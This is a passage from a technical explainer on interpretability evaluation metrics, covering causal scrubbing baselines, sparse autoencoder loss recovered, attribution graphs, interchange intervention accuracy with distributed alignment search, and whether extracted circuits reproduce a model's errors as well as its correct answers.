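The authors also became less sure how to read the scores. One wrote of results such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This author would have been inclined to accept 95% as basically correct, but couldn't tell whether a lower score meant an explanation lacked minor details or was too incomplete to use. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

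Redwood Research also warned that a false explanation can pass, for example when it omits components that work against the behaviour. They proposed letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. An explanation would then have to include every mechanism that matters.

### How a high percentage can hide a large gap

The baseline in the bracket test had a loss of 4.30 because the model is very confident, so randomly reassigning its answers often makes them confidently wrong. A much simpler predictor, which always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% because 26% of the sequences are balanced, has a far lower loss of 0.573. The last column below shows the scores recalculated with this constant guess as the zero point.

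| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered, as published | Loss recovered against a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, equal count and nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Adding the opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Adding details for the counting heads | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Adding details for the nesting head | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Adding both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

By this standard, the most detailed explanation is worse than ignoring the brackets. Its 72% still has some meaning, because the scrubbed model gives the right answer 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The scrubbed model's loss is high partly because it remains very confident when it is wrong. The team chose random reassignment to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, but conceded that they should have reported the constant guess as well.

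The same problem affects learned features. Researchers often test an autoencoder, the second network that finds these features, by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring the loss. The usual baseline sets the activations to zero, which can severely degrade a language model's performance.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered about 98% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place of those activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

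The two figures are compatible because the baseline has such a high loss and because loss falls slowly as developers add compute. If the full model has a loss of 2.0 and the baseline a loss of 10.0, recovering 98% of the gap leaves a loss of 2.16. The extra 0.16 is small compared with the gap of 8.0 but may be large compared with the differences in loss between generations of models. The compute comparison is a more meaningful way to judge the extra loss, though it doesn't imply that the altered GPT-4 has the same abilities or makes the same mistakes as a smaller model.

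Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested a more ambitious replacement, substituting learned features for all the MLP layers of an 18-layer Anthropic model. They measured agreement on the next token instead of loss. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, all of which the original got right with a confidence below 80%. Including easier prompts would probably have raised the figure. Because the original got every prompt right, the test doesn't show whether the substitute reproduces the model's errors.

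### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues built this substitute, which they call a replacement model, to trace how a model arrives at a particular word. Its parts are features from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the outputs of the MLP layers accurately with few active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

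A model that gives the same top answer as the original half the time isn't a good basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's imitation as an error term, and fix the attention patterns (where each head attends) and the layer normalization at their values on that prompt.

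The local model's output matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features explain anything. The output would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. Loss recovered would be 100% in either case, so a score has to measure how much of the answer came through the features rather than the error terms.

An attribution graph makes it possible to trace influence. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The weight of an edge is the first node's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. With attention and normalization fixed, a feature's input is the sum of the weights of the edges leading into it. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

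The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each running through features that promote the word's first letter.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Both scores for these graphs use the absolute value of each edge's influence, as a share of the total absolute influence on the node it points to.

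- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be followed back to the prompt's tokens through features alone, without starting at an error node.
- The **completeness score** is the share of incoming influence that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its influence from one feature, that feature gets 80% from a second feature, and the second feature gets 80% from a token. At each step, the other 20% comes from an error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, because only that share of the influence traces back to the token. The completeness score is 0.80, because features or tokens account for 80% of the input at every step. With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would be 0.11.

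For attribution graphs, a perfect completeness score is 1, whereas in the ablation version it is 0. The graph version measures, without any ablation, how much of the traced influence has a source in the graph.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their usual settings keep about a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full graph. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand to make it readable. Pruning and grouping both leave something out, so the full graph's score doesn't apply to the diagram in a paper.

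A graph could also score perfectly and still leave a large gap in the explanation, because the scores only cover what the graph represents. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. In the indirect object task, the Name Mover Heads choose "Mary" over "John" by attending to "Mary". An attribution graph would take where these heads attend as given, even though that is the main thing to explain if the model answers "John".

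The local replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features in the original model and compared the resulting changes with those the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. This evidence is separate from the two scores, which researchers calculate without intervening on the original model.

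### A traced hallucination

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents answers. They first compared its responses to a familiar name and an unfamiliar one. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays.

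In their account, features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the features for declining. An unfamiliar name doesn't, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model claimed that he plays chess.

This suggests how a hallucination can arise without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the features for declining, but the model had too little information about his papers to answer correctly.

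The Batkin experiment is good evidence that these features influence whether the model answers, because changing them produced the failure. But it doesn't measure how much of a naturally occurring hallucination they account for. The explanation also mainly covers why the model answered instead of declining, not why it chose one wrong title over another.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is their own judgement of how often the method was useful, so it can't be compared with loss recovered or a completeness score. They also caution that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Researchers demonstrating a method can choose prompts that give clear graphs, but an investigator has to explain the prompt on which the model failed.

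## Interchange intervention accuracy: whether the described algorithm predicts the effect of swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), like causal scrubbing, tests whether a stated algorithm describes what the parts of a model compute. Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In an interchange intervention, researchers instead copy in an activation that stands for a different value, and the algorithm has to predict the model's new answer.

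The score is based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables can be matched to a part of the network so that changing the variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect on the answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method for analysing trained networks. Several versions of the definition now exist, and researchers have not agreed on which one suits which situation, according to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026).

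The definition is about changes because an activation can contain information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues showed this on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable off the activations, found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location. Swaps showed that the relation influenced the answer at only a few.

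### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test whether a particular site in the network holds S, researchers take four steps:

1. Run the network on a source prompt, (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at the site.
2. Run it on a base prompt, (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the activation at the site with the saved one.
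3. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and *c* stays 3, so the predicted answer is 12.
4. Check whether the network also answers 12. Without the swap it would answer 6.

A single match is weak evidence. Each number in this source prompt is 3 higher than the corresponding number in the base prompt, so replacing any two of the three base numbers with their source counterparts gives 12. A source prompt of (4, 7, 9) distinguishes most of the possibilities.

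| What the site holds | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after a swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| The total | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| *a* and *b*, not yet added | 12 | 14 |

The last row gives the same answers as the first, whatever the prompts. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test whether they can swap *a* by itself. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) did this with a copy of GPT-2 small they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to the fourth layer, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added them. By the eleventh layer, they could swap only the total.

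The hypothesis that the site holds the total scored 100% at every layer, including those where the model had not added any of the numbers. If a site holds all three numbers, swapping it transfers everything needed to compute the total, so the model always produces the source prompt's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it doesn't specify how the network computes the total from the numbers.

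IIA is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)]

The sum runs over D, the set of pairs of a base prompt b and a source prompt s. N(b ← s) is the network's answer on b with the site's activation taken from s, and A(b ← s) is the algorithm's answer on b with the variable's value taken from s. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. If they match on 80 of 100 swaps, IIA is 0.80. Researchers usually test only a sample of the possible swaps, so the score should come with a confidence interval, as Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

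### Why the score needs a floor

A site that has no effect on the answer can score well above 0. If the base prompt is (1, 2, 3) and the source prompt is (2, 1, 7), S is 3 in both, so the algorithm predicts that the answer stays at 6. Swapping the irrelevant site also leaves the answer at 6, so the swap counts as a success. If the algorithm predicts no change for 40% of the swaps in a test, such a site scores 0.40, provided the network answers the base prompts correctly.

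The floor depends on the task. With random digits, *a* + *b* is the same in both prompts for only 6.7% of pairs. The floor is much higher when there are only two possible answers, because many swaps then leave the answer unchanged.

One way to account for the floor is to rescale the score, as with the empty-circuit baseline for faithfulness:

(IIA − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.40, an IIA of 0.80 rescales to 0.67. Another way to correct for the floor is to count only the swaps that should change the answer, which Geiger and colleagues call impactful. A site that has no effect on the answer then scores 0. But the swaps that should leave the answer unchanged are also useful, because they catch sites that carry more information than the algorithm assigns to them. For example, swapping a site that carries the total from (2, 1, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives 10 instead of 6. Reporting accuracy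 separately for the two kinds of swap preserves both pieces of information.

### Finding the site by training

In the worked example, we assumed we knew which site to test. In a real network, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find such variables by training.

An activation of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per neuron. Rotating the axes gives a new set, each a mixture of neurons. DAS looks for a rotation that puts the variable on a few of the new axes, which together are called a subspace:

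1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of axes to swap.
2. Rotate the activations from the base and source prompts, copy the chosen axes from source to base, and rotate the result back.
3. Let the network finish its run, and compute the loss against the answer that the algorithm predicts.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat with other pairs of prompts.
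5. Measure IIA on pairs that were not used for training.

DAS trains its search to make the network agree with the algorithm, so a high IIA reflects both what the network contains and how much freedom the search has. The main objections to DAS concern this freedom.

### The price-tagging test on Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from small networks trained for one task to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The paper's variant of the method, Boundless DAS, also learns how many axes to swap. Its rotation alone had 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

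The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Wu and colleagues used only brackets between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because the model made errors outside that range. Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 85%. They tested four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly, and measured a baseline for each by replacing the trained rotation with a random one.

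| Algorithm | Variable matched to the network | Floor | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower amount | About 0.50 | At or above 0.85 |
| Left and right boundary | That, and whether the price is below the upper amount | About 0.50 | At or above 0.85 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two amounts | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |
| Bracket identity | The two amounts together | About 0.60 | About 0.72 |

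Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the boundaries. The left-boundary algorithm is a less detailed version of the one with both boundaries, so the two high scores are compatible. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state from which it answers correctly.

The two rejected algorithms show how much can go into a partial score. A score of 0.72 is about halfway between 0.60 and the model's 85% accuracy, if we take those as the floor and ceiling. It is also the highest score from three training runs at the best location.

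The Alpaca study was an early demonstration on a model that is small by today's standards. The debate that followed was mostly over whether a trained swap can be trusted.

### Swaps that open an unused route

Later in 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

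Suppose a site has two neurons. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the variable's value, but it doesn't affect any later part of the network. The second is always 0 on real prompts, although changing it would affect later parts. The network computes its answer elsewhere. The site's activation is (−1, 0) on the base prompt and (1, 0) on the source prompt.

Swapping either neuron, or both, does not change the answer. But DAS can also swap along a diagonal axis that mixes the two neurons equally, which moves the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, later parts of the network respond, and the answer may change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Training favours this axis because it raises the score, and the result looks like a site where the network stores and uses the variable.

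Wu, Geiger and many of their collaborators on the Alpaca study published a reply in 2024. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first point is plausible because almost any axis that training finds will include some part that later layers ignore. Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the original criticism.

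The reply bears on how common illusions are and how to recognise them, but the toy example still shows that they are possible. A high IIA alone therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the subspace on ordinary prompts. Swapping the whole site is a useful check. In the toy example this has no effect, so the effect of the diagonal swap must come from a combination of activity that the network doesn't produce on its own.

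### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, which assumes that networks represent variables along straight directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if researchers may use any reversible map instead. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

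- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Each layer's activation still determines what the input was.
- Each layer has some activation that would produce any given answer.
- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activation still determines the input, a flexible map can calculate any variable from the activation, even one that the network never computes. Each answer is also produced by some activation, so the map can turn the swapped value into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

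The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's variable was whether the giver is mentioned first or second.

Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task, but the flexible maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. In the largest model, which began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Rotation scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only once it was fully trained.

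Flexible maps can also hide where in a network the variables are represented. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, rotations found the variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while flexible maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

The result is limited because IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training. The maps had partly memorised the training names, so new names are a good test of whether a map has found something in the model. The result is also weaker evidence against rotations, which can't fit everything. On Alpaca, the same training procedure reached an IIA of only 0.72 for two of the four algorithms.

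Even rotations can produce misleading scores. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and noted that earlier studies had obtained above-chance scores with DAS on random networks. The floor in the Alpaca study was the score of an untrained rotation, so it doesn't show how high a trained one could score on a network that had learned nothing. An IIA is easier to interpret if researchers also train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights and report that map's score.

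Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They suggest using rotations when there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

### What a score of 0.8 can hide

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis in which 70% of the swaps succeed is mostly right or completely misleading. The same question arises at 80%, and two experiments with GPT-2 small show that such an analysis can be misleading.

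In the first experiment, Pîslar and colleagues studied a model that had learned to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At the tenth layer, each of the algorithms they compared reached an IIA of 0.8 on all 64. The algorithms differed in which value the site was supposed to hold, for example X itself or X after any negation.

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.8 is almost no evidence in the logic task but substantial evidence in the addition task, mostly because the floors differ. In the logic task, swapping X changes its value half the time, and that change affects the answer only when Y is true, which is half of those times. About 75% of swaps should therefore leave the answer unchanged, so a site that does nothing scores about 0.75. The equivalent floor for a single number in the addition task is 0.10.

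In the second experiment, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Bucketing the Good Apples*) trained the model to compute "(P and Q) or R", where each of the three conditions was true half the time. They used DAS to search for a site that held the final answer and found a site with an IIA of about 0.78, but further analysis showed that it held only R.

A site that holds only R should in fact score about 0.81 on the hypothesis that it holds the final answer:

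| "P and Q" in the two prompts | Share of swaps | Swaps that agree with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 9/16 | All, because R alone decides the answer |
| True in both | 1/16 | All, because the answer is always "true" |
| True in only one | 6/16 | Half |

The total accuracy is 13/16, or 0.81, even though the hypothesis is wrong about what the site holds. Subtracting the floor, which is only about 0.53 here, would not have exposed the mistake. Looking at which swaps failed did expose it, because the failures were concentrated in pairs where "P and Q" differed.

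### Combining algorithms

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried to find the prompts on which an algorithm holds. They took 1,000 prompts, tested all one million ordered pairs, and connected two prompts if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer. They then looked for the largest group in which every prompt was connected to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because one failed swap is enough to keep a prompt out of the group.

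Their alternative is to set a minimum IIA and assign different inputs to different algorithms. A network might add *a* and *b* first for some inputs and hold the numbers separately for others. The procedure gives each algorithm as many inputs as it can while keeping the IIA among them above the minimum. The remaining inputs go to the trivial model. The share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm is the strength of the explanation, so a high IIA with a low strength means the explanation is accurate but covers few inputs.

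In the logic task, single algorithms with an IIA of 1.0 covered at most 50% of the inputs. One combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. In the addition task, combinations also covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1.0.

Some of this gain is automatic, because a combination offers more algorithms to choose from for each input. The procedure also uses the results of the swaps to assign inputs to algorithms. The logic task has only 64 inputs, so none are left to test whether the assignment would hold on new ones.

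### Sorting inputs into buckets

The bucketing method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026 adds such a test. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a site for the proposed variable, for example with DAS.
3. Connect prompts whose swaps succeed in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. This group is the bucket on which the algorithm holds, and the remaining prompts may form further buckets.
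4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new prompt belongs to, using either simple descriptions of the prompt or the model's own learned features.

In the logic task, the main bucket contained mostly prompts where "P and Q" was false. Li and colleagues then treated "P and Q" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure on it, which recovered the full calculation and showed that the model computed "(P and Q) or R" instead of the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

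They also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt listed ten groups of items, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model retrieves the answer by the group's position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of prompt pairs. The hypothesis held when the question was about one of the first three groups or the last one, and failed for the six in between.

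This pattern held on new prompts. IIA was 0.90 on the prompts a classifier selected using only the group's position, and 0.98 on those a classifier selected using learned features. A report could therefore state where the positional explanation applies, which is more useful than an average over all ten positions.

The third test shows how a high IIA within a bucket can mislead. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but they found two buckets with an IIA of about 98%, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should never change the answer, so a site that does nothing would also score close to 100% on a bucket of such cities. Only swaps between languages test whether the site carries the language,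 and those mostly failed. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups and doesn't represent language in general.

Geiger and colleagues guarded against this in 2021 by requiring at least one swap in the group that should change the answer. Requiring a minimum share of such swaps would be a stronger safeguard. The positional bucket avoids this problem because it mixes prompts about different positions, and swaps between them should change the answer.

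Li and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues both kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which separates errors in the explanation from errors by the model. But this also removes the failures that an investigator needs to explain. An algorithm meant to explain a failure has to predict the wrong answer, and swaps can test whether it does. Suppose an investigator thinks that GPT-2 small answers "John" because a site has marked "Mary" as the repeated name. Copying that site's activation from a prompt where the model fails into one where it succeeds should produce the wrong name, and the reverse swap should correct the failure. The IIA over these swaps, compared with its floor, would measure how often the proposed algorithm predicts the error.

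## Whether a circuit reproduces the errors as well as the correct answers

Researchers usually look for a circuit on a task the model mostly gets right, so the circuit may explain only the successes. For example, if the IOI circuit gives the right name on prompts where GPT-2 small gives the wrong one, the failure must depend on something outside the circuit.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce errors as well as correct answers by comparing them with their models separately on successes and failures. An average over both can hide a difference in how well the circuit matches the model, as in the earlier four-prompt example.

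### Correct agreement and error agreement

The test starts with the full model. Researchers sort the prompts into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and keep this division for every circuit they test. They then run the circuit alone on both groups and calculate two shares:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's failing prompts on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

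A circuit that always gives the right answer has a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a looser measure, the share of failing prompts on which the circuit gives any wrong answer. Suppose a model fails on 100 prompts that each have several possible answers. The circuit gives the model's wrong answer on 40 of them, a different wrong answer on 25 and the right answer on 35. Its error agreement is 40%, and it scores 65% on the looser measure. The 35 correct answers suggest that the circuit lacks whatever caused the model's errors on those prompts. On the 25 prompts with a different wrong answer, the circuit also fails, but something outside it seems to determine which wrong answer the model gives. When there are only two possible answers, as in IOI, the two measures are always equal.

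### The tasks and the circuits

The study covers eight task-model pairs. In each, the model chooses from a fixed list of one-token answers, such as the two names in IOI, 14 parameter names in the docstring task, or the letters of a multiple-choice question.

| Task | Model | Test prompts | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 100,000 | 884 (0.9%) |
| Docstring | Four-layer attention-only model | 10,000 | 3,536 (35%) |
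| Science questions, easier set | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,188 | 91 (8%) |
| Science questions, easier set | Gemma 2 2B | 1,188 | 261 (22%) |
| Science questions, harder set | Llama 3.1 8B | 586 | 122 (21%) |
| Science questions, harder set | Gemma 2 2B | 586 | 237 (40%) |
| Science questions, harder set | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 586 | 271 (46%) |
| Subtraction | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 56 (6%) |

The researchers left out three tasks because the models made too few errors on them. GPT-2 small makes none on the greater-than task, and the other two had seven and five errors.

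The circuits tested for IOI and the docstring task were the published manual ones and those found by ACDC and EAP-IG. Edge Pruning was also tested on IOI. All three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts it gets wrong, so the search didn't specifically reward right answers. The circuits for the other six combinations came from EAP-IG and varied in size.

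### The gap on indirect object identification

The table gives correct agreement first and error agreement second, in per cent.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (26 heads) | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| ACDC | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

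Under mean ablation, the circuits match 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The manual circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 in this test, yet it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one.

Choosing between the two names at random would give an error agreement of 50%, and only one of the twelve results is above that. This makes the higher error agreement under resampling hard to interpret. Resampling can make a circuit's answers less reliable, and on a failing IOI prompt any switch away from the right name counts as a match. The manual circuit's error agreement rises by 25 points under resampling, but its correct agreement falls by 8 points.

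A single agreement figure for both groups of prompts would hide the problem. The model is wrong on only 0.9% of the prompts, so the manual circuit's overall agreement under mean ablation is 98.8%. A circuit that always gave the right name would score higher, at 99.1%, without reproducing any of the errors.

*Cohen's kappa* is a way to correct for this. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses it to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks:

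κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share for two independent systems with the same accuracies. For the manual circuit, these are about 98.75% and 98.50%, which gives a kappa of 0.17. A perfect match would score 1, and the circuit that always gives the right name would score 0. Kappa doesn't check whether two wrong answers are the same, so it can't replace error agreement for tasks with more than two possible answers.

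### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

On the docstring task, the manual circuit has a correct agreement of 77.1% and an error agreement of 35.8% under mean ablation, a gap of 41 points. Under resampling the gap is only 8 points, mostly because correct agreement falls to 47.2%, while error agreement barely rises. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if both agreement figures are high.

Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit for the same task matches 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Guessing among 14 parameter names would match about 7%, so the circuit reproduces many of the errors. Its faithfulness, 0.651, is the lowest of any docstring result. The manual circuit scores 1.017 but matches about half as many errors, so choosing between the two by faithfulness would favor the one that explains fewer failures.

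The gap also appears on tasks where errors are common. Gemma 2 2B gets 38% of the harder science questions wrong in the set that the researchers used to find its circuits. With 1% of the model's connections, the circuit matches 80.3% of the correct answers but 54.4% of the errors. The distance score CMD, for which 0 is perfect, is only 0.055 for this model and task, so a good score across circuit sizes doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the errors well either.

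### Whether errors are just closer calls

A circuit may fail to reproduce a model's errors because the model prefers the wrong answer by only a small margin, so a slight difference between the circuit and the model can flip the answer. Correct answers tend to have larger margins, so the same difference would not flip them.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for the logit gap between the model's top two answers by pairing each error with a correct answer whose gap differed by at most 0.1 logits. On IOI they found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the paired errors. The difference between the two match rates remained in all twelve IOI results after pairing, although it sometimes shrank considerably. For EAP-IG under resampling, it fell from 46 percentage points to 22.

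The science questions give a different result. On the harder set, a circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections matches 80.0% of all the correct answers but only 46.7% of those paired with equally close errors. It matches slightly more of the errors, 54.9%. On the easier set, Gemma 2 2B still has gaps of 15 to 21 points with circuits of 5% to 20% of the connections. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors had a partner, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

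Small margins therefore explain much of the gap on some multiple-choice tasks but little of it for the manual IOI circuit. That circuit reliably gives the right name on prompts where the model is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, which suggests it lacks something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

### Giving errors more weight

When a search uses data with few errors, one remedy is to give those errors more weight. For IOI, Zhang and colleagues changed ACDC's objective so that errors made up half of the total weight. Error agreement under mean ablation rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a test set with 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, this means matching about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

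Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar result, with error agreement of 44.2% and correct agreement of 91.4%. Taking the replacement activations from prompts where the model fails raised error agreement, but so did adding a constant to the repeated name's logit, with about the same loss of correct answers. If a constant does as well, the improvement isn't evidence that the circuit has captured the cause of particular errors.

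In one case, correcting the circuit's output improved both error agreement and correct agreement. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, the researchers fitted a constant for each answer letter and added it to the circuit's logits. On 169 questions not used for the fitting, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Unlike the full model, the circuit seems to have been systematically biased towards certain letters. The fitted constants remove this bias but don't show which components normally counteract it.

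### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that the manual IOI circuit lacks. A head can matter at only some token positions, so they searched over pairs of head and position. They considered 3,574 possible additions, covering all 144 heads.

The search started from the original 26 heads and repeated two steps. The researchers first used gradients to quickly estimate which additions would help most, then tested the best candidates, alone and in groups, by running the enlarged circuit. They maximized a score that rewarded error agreement, with a penalty for losing more than half a point in correct agreement and a small penalty for each addition. Afterwards they removed every addition the circuit did not need.

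This left 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the results under mean ablation were:

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| With the 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.11% |
| With random additions of the same structure | Not reported | 17.33–41.33% (median 29.33%) |
| Original with a constant favouring the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.44% |

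Neither control explains the whole improvement. The median random addition doubles the error agreement, so some of the gain comes from restoring almost any part of the model, but no random set came close to 75%. The constant, chosen to match the enlarged circuit's correct agreement, makes the circuit err more often in general but reproduces far fewer of the model's errors than the enlarged circuit does. The enlarged circuit must therefore identify the prompts on which the model fails.

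The gain looks smaller in absolute terms. The enlarged circuit matches the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of only 31 prompts out of 26,000, and it has more than three times as many parts as the original. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, compared with 0.41 on the first set and more than the half-point limit the researchers had set. The improvement doesn't depend on mean ablation, however. Under resampling, the additions raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

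### How the missing heads lead to the wrong name

The researchers traced how the additions change the answer on the 137 newly matched errors and found two routes, both through heads already in the circuit.

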